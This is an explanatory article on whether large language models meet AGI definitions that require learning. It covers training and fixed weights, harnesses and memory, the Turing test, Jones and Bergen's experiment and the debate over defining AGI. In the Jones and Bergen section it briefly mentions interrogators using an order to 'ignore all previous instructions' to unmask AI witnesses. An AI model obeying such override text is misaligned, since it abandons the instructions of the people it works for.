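# Large language models and definitions of AGI that require learning, adaptation and generalisation

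## How a language model learns, and what changes after its release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with intelligence about as broad as a person's, able to take on almost any intellectual task. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Some definitions are based on how much a system can already do. Others require that it learn new things by itself, adapt to unfamiliar situations and generalise beyond what people taught it. The debate most often concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. LLMs learn an enormous amount, but nearly all of the learning that changes the network itself happens before the public can use it, which matters a great deal under any definition that requires learning.

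### From raw text to a released model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, which pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. The strengths of these connections are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts various weights so that the network does better. Everything the network learns from training is stored in the weights, with no separate file of facts. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a short course from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the facts that a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text.

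Predicting text is the work of the first stage, pre-training. Developers collect and clean a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The algorithm then shifts the weights so that the token which really did come next would have received a higher one. Written out, pre-training searches for the weights *w* that make the sum of

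−log *p*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; *w*)

as small as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole training text. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the sum, and a confident right one adds almost nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The product is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not yet much use as an assistant.

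Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant by changing its weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can be based on people's preferences between answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or on an automatic check of the result, such as running code the model wrote. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer.

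After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stop changing. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights of a model under an existing identifier and to giving any updated version a new one. It also warns that the software around the model, such as its safety filters and the logic that picks among probable tokens, can change while the weights stay the same, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour. So if a model's answer to a question changes between May and June, that alone is not evidence that it has learned.

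What happens in use fits in one line. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. With the weights written in, that is

*y* = *f*(*w*, *c*),

where *y* is the reply and *c* is whatever the context window holds. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time: the conversation so far, any documents, the model's own notes, and the reply itself as it grows. After release *w* is constant. Anything from Monday that is to affect a reply on Tuesday must therefore be somewhere in *c*, unless somebody changes *w*. (Most assistants choose among likely tokens with some randomness, so the same *w* and *c* can give differently worded replies. The underlying probabilities do not move.)

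### The software around the model

Few people use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An agent is a model together with software that runs it in a loop, so that the model acts, receives the result and acts again. This software, called the harness, gives the model observations, carries out its actions and determines what carries over from one step to the next.

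The word "harness" has several uses, including a programmer's harness for running tests. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) names four elements that an agent harness must have: a loop, a set of tools, some management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one means of control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic's programming product Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it. On de Macedo's account, a harness is engineering around the model, so it need not retrain anything.

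*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness more narrowly, as a context-management system meant to give the model exactly the context the task needs at every step. In the formula, the developer's training produces *w* and the harness assembles *c*.

### One correction and four places to keep it

Suppose a firm's financial year starts on 1 April. On Monday an employee asks an AI assistant which quarter 10 May falls in. The assistant counts from January and answers "the second". The employee explains that the firm's year starts in April, so the answer is the first. On Tuesday the employee asks the same question again.

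The correction may be gone. Programmers who use Claude directly work through an interface that is stateless by default, so their software has to send the full conversation with each request (Anthropic, *Using the Messages API*). If Tuesday's request contains only the question, *w* and *c* are the same as at the start of Monday, and the most likely answer is again "the second". Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes the same problem in working agents, which resolve a difficult customer request one day and start from zero when it comes back the next.

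If the employee reopens Monday's conversation, the application sends the old exchange along with the new question, so the correction is in the context window and can shape the reply. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that examples or feedback in the context improve the model's performance without changing its weights. The newest Claude models accept up to a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. But accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows longer, and an agent that spends Monday afternoon reading files can fill the window.

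Some chat interfaces then drop the oldest messages first, and the correction would go with them. The other remedy is compaction, which shortens a long context into a summary or stored state. Anthropic says that in its own products, the application holds back the user's next message and asks the model to summarise everything so far. The application then replaces the conversation with the summary and sends the model the message. Tuesday's answer now depends on whether the summary includes the remark about April. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of research on how AI systems go on learning, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that compaction can silently undo a hard-won improvement because the summary leaves out the reason for it.

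A new conversation on Tuesday needs a record that lasts beyond the old one. Anthropic uses the term "written memory" for a method in which the model writes a note during one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of later ones. Other systems keep a larger store outside the model and fetch only what seems relevant. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes such a store, have the agent write a rule in "when–then" form after each finished task and search the rules during later tasks. Here the rule might be: when someone asks for a quarter, count from 1 April. Such a rule takes little effort to write, a person can read and correct it, and it can last for months. It may fail because it is too narrow ("10 May is in the first quarter"), because the search misses it, or because the firm moves its financial year to January and leaves the old rule in the store.

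In all these cases, the network is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday. If the correction had gone into the weights, the model could give the right answer with only the question in its context. A firm that runs its own copy of a model could in principle train it further overnight. For the ordinary user of a commercial assistant, any such change would be slower and less certain. Anthropic (2026), in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, lists user feedback and data that users have permitted for training among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The employee's correction could thus contribute to a later model, long after Tuesday. However, it would be unsuitable for a model that serves everybody, since most other firms have their own financial years.

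Changing weights also has drawbacks. Tablan and colleagues list the training equipment required, the risk of catastrophic forgetting (the loss of old abilities when a network's weights are updated on new material), and the need for new evaluation and safety checks with every update. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model recites a newly stored fact more easily than it uses the fact together with other knowledge. For example, the assistant might reliably state that the firm's year starts on 1 April but still wrongly place 10 May in the second quarter.

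### Learning, adaptation, generalisation and autonomy

People would happily say of several of these cases that the assistant "learned". Definitions of AGI turn on differences that the word blurs.

Adaptation is a change of behaviour that suits a new situation, whether or not it has any lasting effect. A thermostat adapts by turning the heating on when the room cools, and it does this the same way on its thousandth winter evening as on its first. An assistant that answers "the first quarter" a minute after being corrected has also adapted. If it answers "the second" again on Tuesday, it has only adapted.

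Learning requires something to persist. Hou and colleagues accept that extra computation at the time of use can improve a single answer, but they count it as continual learning only if information from the episode goes back into the system and affects what it does later. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, is stricter and considers the "learning" in in-context learning a misnomer if the word implies a permanent update, because the model adjusts temporarily while its internal parameters stay the same. The reopened conversation is hard to classify under either view, because it carries Monday's correction into Tuesday but loses it when the employee starts a new conversation.

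Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those the learner learned from. A pupil who memorises the answers to last year's examination has learned something and kept it, but fails when a question is reworded. Erden gives the example of a network that is meant to recognise dogs, which should learn what dogs have in common rather than the coat colour or size of the few breeds in its pictures. A fair test for the assistant is a date that nobody mentioned on Monday, such as 20 November, which is in the fourth quarter of the calendar year but the third quarter of this firm's year. Asking about 11 May would show very little, so a definition that requires generalisation also has to specify how different the new cases must be.

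Learning is autonomous when the system itself seeks, selects and retains what it needs, without engineers retraining it. If engineers retrain a model on users' corrections, the new version has learned and may well generalise, but the learning was not autonomous because the engineers chose the material, ran the training and judged the result. Hou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to notes. When programmers keep revising a file of rules for a coding assistant, the assistant gets better, but it is not learning autonomously because people make the revisions.

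The Monday correction falls somewhere in between. The employee supplied the fact, so the assistant did not seek it, but if the assistant wrote the note unprompted, it selected and retained the fact itself. Being told things does not disqualify a learner, since schoolchildren are also told much of what they learn. A more autonomous assistant would notice that its quarterly totals disagreed with the firm's accounts, look for the cause, find the financial calendar and store the rule before anybody complained.

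### What the definitions apply to

Each definition of AGI that mentions learning therefore raises the question of which of these four it requires, and of what. The thing being judged could be the bare model, the model with its harness, or the developer's whole process of releasing new versions. Whether the employee's correction counts as learning depends on which of these is judged. If the correction ends up in a note, the bare model has retained nothing, but the model with its harness has learned. If it ends up in next year's weights, the old model has still retained nothing, and it is the process that replaced it that has learned.

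One argument for judging the bare model is that people built the harness, and Hou and colleagues observe that a substantial part of an agent's growing capability resides in this scaffolding. An argument for judging the whole system is that users only ever deal with the whole system, and nobody concludes that people who keep diaries cannot learn. The comparison with diaries is imperfect, because someone who loses a diary has still learned much of what was in it, whereas a released model without its notes is the same as it was on the day of release.

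Successive versions of a model gain abilities that earlier ones lacked, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities accumulating over repeated rounds of training after deployment. But if the developer's whole process counts as learning, the learner includes a large staff of engineers. Similarly, we don't usually say that an engine learns when a car maker improves its engines from year to year.

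Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One position that Hou and colleagues review is that the lack of continual learning (improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before) is the main bottleneck on the way to AGI. Another is that, with enough context, computation and memory, a system of several models will behave indistinguishably from one that learns continually, without any change to the weights. The dispute is partly empirical and partly about what has to do the learning. Hou and colleagues think that harnesses already do some of the job of continual learning but don't amount to it, chiefly because people still make so many of the changes by hand.

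## How the Turing test shaped early definitions of machine intelligence

In a 1950 article, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its written conversation from a person's. This was the best-known standard for machine intelligence for decades, and it did not require a machine to learn. Fewer people remember the last part of the article, where Turing discussed teaching. He thought the most promising way to build a machine that could pass the test was to make a simple one and educate it.

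### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Turing remarks that trying to answer the question by studying how people normally use the words would mean conducting an opinion poll.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and may describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can type the same sentence. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. Later in the article, a man takes the woman's part. In the usual modern version, one person and one machine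 both claim to be the human.

The conversation is typed so that looks and voices don't affect the result. Turing wanted to separate physical abilities sharply from intellectual ones, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. The questions can cover almost any subject. His examples ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but such an error could help a machine pass for a person.

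Turing admitted that the imitation game may be too hard on machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but differs from what people do. He called this objection very strong but answered that it need not trouble anybody if some machine does play the game well. Failing the game therefore proves little about whether a machine can think, although passing counts in its favour.

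Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of around 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Manchester computer of 1950 had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, so he was assuming that memory would grow about six-thousandfold. People often shorten the forecast, as *Understanding Is a Process* does, to the claim that a machine would pass by the year 2000. Fooling people three times in ten is much easier than being indistinguishable from a person. In 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London nevertheless used 30 per cent as a pass mark, and announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling 33 per cent of the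 judges.

### The child machine

Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind by hand. He reckoned that the latter might take sixty people fifty years of steady work, if they never had to throw anything away, and he wanted a faster method. He hoped that the child program would be fairly simple, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster.

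Turing proposed teaching a "child machine" partly through rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat actions that shortly preceded a punishment signal and more likely to repeat those that preceded a reward. Developers now use the same basic idea, called reinforcement learning, to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Turing thought these signals carried too little information by themselves, so the teacher would also give the machine instructions in some language. He had taught one child machine a few things, but thought his methods were too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also warned that the teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine.

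The rules of Turing's imitation game do not test whether a machine learned its abilities or can still learn. His article treats learning as a way to produce a good player, but the interrogator questions only the finished machine. A machine that sixty programmers had written line by line would therefore play on the same terms as one that had been taught. People who later adopted the test without Turing's ideas about teaching machines were following the rules as he wrote them.

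The programs that people entered in such tests show how little learning mattered. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, followed rules that its programmer had written. The Loebner Prize was a competition that put the Turing test into practice. Simulated typing errors helped to fool its judges, perhaps more than intelligence did, according to the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*.

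### What the test made standard

The Turing test gave researchers a human standard for machine intelligence and the rule that a machine should be judged by its behaviour, without examining its internal workings. Both survive in the phrase "human-level AI". IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* summarises a 2023 survey by Google DeepMind in a list of approaches to defining AGI that begins with the Turing test. Human-level performance on cognitive tasks appears further down, and the ability to learn new tasks is a separate entry. The survey thus treats matching people and being able to learn as different ideas, although every healthy person who sets the human standard can also learn.

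Turing's choice of conversation has also lasted. *AI and its consequences for the written word* still describes his test as something of a gold standard, and notes that a chatbot makes people feel that somebody is at the other end, which a computer printing thousands of correct decimals rarely does. Some forecasting questions about when AGI will arrive include a Turing test among their conditions. Many other modern tests use exam questions or programming problems instead of conversation, but the results are still compared with human performance.

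Later versions of the Turing test have mostly kept its single sitting. In a five-minute conversation, the interrogator cannot tell a witness who will remember it tomorrow from one who will not. The interrogator could teach the witness an invented word and ask for it three messages later, but this would only test whether the witness can use new information while it is still on the screen. Testing whether the witness retains the word would require the interrogator to return the next day, which no round of the game provides for.

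### A machine that passes from stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without being able to learn. A test of fixed length has room for only a finite number of typed conversations, so programmers with unlimited time could write them all out and keep every one in which the witness's side makes sense. Each time the interrogator typed a message, the machine would search this list for a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and print the next line. Block concluded that such a machine would pass the test but have the intelligence of a toaster.

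The machine does not change during or after the conversation. It also never generalises, because its programmers have already prepared a reply to every message it can receive. If the interrogator is allowed one more minute than the programmers planned for, the machine has nothing to print.

Nobody could build a machine that passes the Turing test by storing a reply to every possible message. If messages are limited to 300 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, a single message has 27³⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁴²⁹, while the visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one string in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, the list of possible opening messages would be far too long to store. Any real machine that passes must therefore compose suitable answers to messages that nobody prepared it for, which is a kind of generalisation.

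In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin grants that the table would be too large but considers this irrelevant, because the example is about what intelligence means and only needs an unintelligent system that could in principle produce the right outputs. He adds that language models show such a system need not be bigger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. His main point still holds. A good conversation with a real machine is evidence that it isn't using a stored list, but that doesn't make passing the test a definition of intelligence, especially of an intelligence that learns.

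In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for answering Chinese notes in Chinese. His answers satisfy the readers outside, though he understands none of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his objection as the claim that no amount of success in behaviour could ever settle whether a system understands. The best-known reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, book and notes may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word. A definition of AGI that requires learning can leave this dispute unresolved, since an experimenter can test whether a system keeps new information and uses it later without first deciding whether the system understands it.

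Stevan Harnad argued that conversation covers too little of what people do. His Total Turing Test, set out in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), requires a robot that is indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in how it deals with objects and people. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, by researchers at Brown University, makes a related argument about language models, comparing them to very sophisticated calculators for words. One can object that intelligence does not require a body, since people with severe paralysis remain intelligent. Harnad also held that the performance should last a lifetime. This requirement is more relevant to learning than the robot body is, because a machine that interacts with the same people for years has to remember what they told it.

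### Jones and Bergen's experiment

A machine has now passed the Turing test under controlled conditions. Jones and Bergen (2025) first reported this in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 with a longer follow-up experiment.

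The first two studies had 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time, with at most 300 characters per message. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which one was human, how confident they were and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in a little over four minutes.

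The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. The language models had a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played with a longer "persona" prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The figures below give the share of games in which interrogators took the AI system for the human. At 50 per cent, interrogators are doing no better than chance.

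| AI witness | Students, 5 minutes | Online volunteers, 5 minutes | Both groups | Online volunteers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
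| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators pick the human no more often than chance would allow. They acknowledge that any system could pass if careless interrogators guessed at random, so they included ELIZA as a check, and interrogators reliably identified it as the machine. GPT-4.5 with its persona would pass even if a tie did not count, because interrogators chose it over the real person in 185 of 254 games. The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. By the same criterion, even GPT-4.5 without the persona could be counted as passing among the online volunteers, though it clearly failed among the students.

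The 15-minute follow-up addressed the complaint that five minutes is too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5. Another 205 online volunteers played 396 games, with nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute test, and could not end a game early. GPT-5 passed, and LLaMa passed again. The researchers still want tests lasting several hours, expert interrogators, and interrogators who practise with feedback.

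Few interrogators asked the chess and arithmetic questions that Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators sent odd messages, such as random keystrokes or an order to ignore all previous instructions, or when they reasoned that a witness must be human because it did not know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures intelligence less than humanlikeness, or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

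The experiment provides some evidence about generalisation, because interrogators could type whatever they liked and the models answered suitably without a stored list of replies. It provides almost none about lasting learning. A model worked from its prompt and the current conversation, so it began its hundredth game as it had begun its first, while its human rivals could carry impressions from one round to the next. The researchers had to write recent news into the prompt because the models' training ended before those events.

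Humans also supplied the persona. GPT-4.5 mostly failed when told only to seem human, but mostly succeeded when told what sort of human to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A more autonomous player would notice over many games that interrogators distrust polished answers, and would change its style. The design gave the models no opportunity to do this, so the results can't show whether they could.

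### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 four UC San Diego scholars argued in *Nature* that language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards, Turing's own among them. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They ask for breadth across subjects and for real depth within them. They do not ask for perfection or for mastery of everything, since no person has either. (Leon Bergen, one of the four, is a different Bergen from the co-author of the Turing test experiment.)

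Chen and colleagues follow Turing in wanting to judge machines as people judge one another, by inferring intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside the head. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of their comment, describes three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier consists of gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the expert tier, and that few people ever get beyond it.

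One reply to the objection that children pick up concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text, is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, responding on Daily Nous, thinks the gap is too large to be only a difference in speed. She takes it as a sign that infants recognise patterns while models depend on sheer quantity. The chess example also shows only that slow learners can become skilled, and whether they are still learning is a separate question. Both chess masters can study a new opening, whereas a released model's weights stay as training left them.

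Another commenter, David Duffy, offers the four a better defence than their own. He compares language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who may not recall earlier conversations, and he doesn't think such a deficit means a person lacks general intelligence. Most people would agree about the patients. Anyone who makes continued learning a condition of general intelligence must either exclude these patients or explain why the condition applies only to machines. One possible explanation is that doctors regard the syndrome as damage to an ability people normally have, while a released model hasn't lost any ability.

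On agency, the four reply that intelligence does not require autonomy. They concede that present models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only to those who consult it, would still count as intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and says he would press a student who gave this reply for much more argument. He has a point, since the example assumes the oracle is accurate without explaining how it would keep up with a changing world.

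Chen and colleagues reject the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine their training text and must therefore fail on new problems. The charge is about generalisation, and tests on unfamiliar problems can settle it better than an analogy can. They also argue that general intelligence does not require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story finds this argument awkward because they define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it a human bias to include movement.

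*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the longer version of one of two replies that appeared in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on tests. Similar behaviour can come from different processes. For example, pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs of people also sorted new photographs correctly, according to the paper without any flexible reasoning. The paper also cites a comparison in which language models often rated news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts where the evidence was thin and people held back. Its three writers say current systems lack, among other things, persistent goals, long-horizon reasoning and independence from human scaffolding. This list describes the models of early 2026,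 and reasoning over long tasks in particular can improve from one release to the next. The objection about scaffolding should outlast any single release, because it concerns who sets the tasks and corrects the mistakes.

The other reply, from Vannacci (2026) in *AI and the human mind*, disputes the comparison between people and machines. He points out that human minds are natural and still poorly understood, whereas engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical prediction of tokens. He argues that this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence, and that only behaviour the known mechanism cannot fully explain could establish AGI. This condition is strange, because a complete neuroscience would then leave no reason to call humans intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does not explain why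 it solves one problem and fails another. Turing expressly wanted to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operate.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, which roughly identifies a mind by what it does. This theory has influenced thinking about AI since Turing's day. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mind, and more test results will not end it. The part about learning is easier to investigate, if a test gives the machine something to learn and enough time to learn it.

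### A Turing test with a training period

Ng proposes such a test in the letter that opened the first 2026 issue of his newsletter, The Batch. In the Turing-AGI Test, the candidate is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and works through a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. A judge designs an experience lasting several days. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

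Ng criticises existing tests because fooling a judge is not useful work and because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any questions published in advance. In his test, the judge can therefore ask any question, as in Turing's, and can also choose any job, which the candidate does not know beforehand. He would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because it would lower inflated expectations.

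Several days of training and feedback give a candidate far more to learn than a casual conversation does. But the candidate is judged on the quality of its work, so a model that had absorbed call-centre manuals in pre-training might pass without learning anything from the training. To isolate learning, a judge could invent a company with unfamiliar products and rules, then compare the system's work with that of an identical copy that had skipped the training. Ng's letter does not require this. It also sets no rule about where the candidate must keep what it was taught, so a system could write everything down on the first day and consult its notes on the third, as a human trainee could.

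## Why people mean different things by AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is almost fifty years younger than the Turing test, and people coined it at least twice. Unlike Turing's game, it has never had an agreed set of rules.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed this early definition, which combined the ability to learn with the ability to do jobs.

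Around 2002, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" to his former employer, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a title for a collection of papers. Neither knew of Gubrud's paper. They wanted to distinguish their goal from "narrow" AI, which does one task. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was working on something trivial. She points out that many narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped the whole field.

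Early AGI researchers were outsiders. Goertzel recalls that people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase", according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. These researchers also expected machines to go well beyond human abilities, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, made AGI its official mission. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported finding "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, and by then the term was appearing in press releases and newspapers.

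The meaning of AGI has changed over time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use the term to mean either superintelligence, which is intelligence far beyond any human's, or something like a soul or consciousness. In his view, a system's generality is separate from its intelligence. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

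### What a definition has to settle

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which humans this means, what they would be outperformed at, and with what tools and memory. Her questions apply to nearly every definition of AGI.

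In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers were unusually exact about which humans AGI should be compared with. They chose skilled adults and graded systems across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as half of these adults, an "expert" one at least as well as 90 per cent, and a "virtuoso" one at least as well as 99 per cent, while a "superhuman" one outperforms them all. The researchers rated that year's chatbots below all of these levels, as "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

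Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, has a far higher standard. He describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, including those of the greatest scientists. One test he has suggested is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. No single person would meet this definition, because it requires the talents of humanity as a whole.

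Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the word "general". He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about, so he has preferred the term "human-level AI". In December 2025 Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but a general one can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that if about two million nerve fibres each carry an on-or-off signal from the eyes, there are 2^(2^2,000,000) possible ways of sorting those signals into two classes, and a brain with a limited number of connections can perform only a minuscule fraction of them. Both points can be true, because Hassabis is talking about what a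 system could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has.

People disagree just as much about how many tasks an AGI must be able to do. The Charter requires "most" valuable work, and Hassabis requires every cognitive ability. The DeepMind researchers did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must do to count as general rather than narrow. Agüera y Arcas doesn't count tasks. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do, and he still says that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and the newest model cannot. Walsh sees such failures as evidence against calling a model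 general, while Agüera y Arcas could accept them and still call it general.

The idea of AGI used to include physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, usually credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. But folding laundry and turning doorknobs proved much harder for machines than calculation. As this became clear, Mitchell says in Scientific American, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Robots may catch up, but a definition that leaves out physical work is easier to satisfy. The Charter doesn't obviously exclude such work, since jobs like nursing and plumbing are economically valuable.

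The Charter explicitly requires autonomy. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, splits the Charter's definition into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough independence to do that work without a person directing each step. The DeepMind researchers rated autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, so a system that only answers questions could count as AGI under their definition. Chen and colleagues did not require autonomy in their *Nature* comment either. Johnson's question about tools and memory raises the related issue of whether to judge a model alone or with its harness.

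Definitions also differ on whether present performance is enough. The Charter concerns the work a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the skill. The DeepMind researchers include learning new skills as one task among others. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. On this view, having read most of the internet counts against a model. A whole family of definitions uses learning itself as the test.

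### One model, several verdicts

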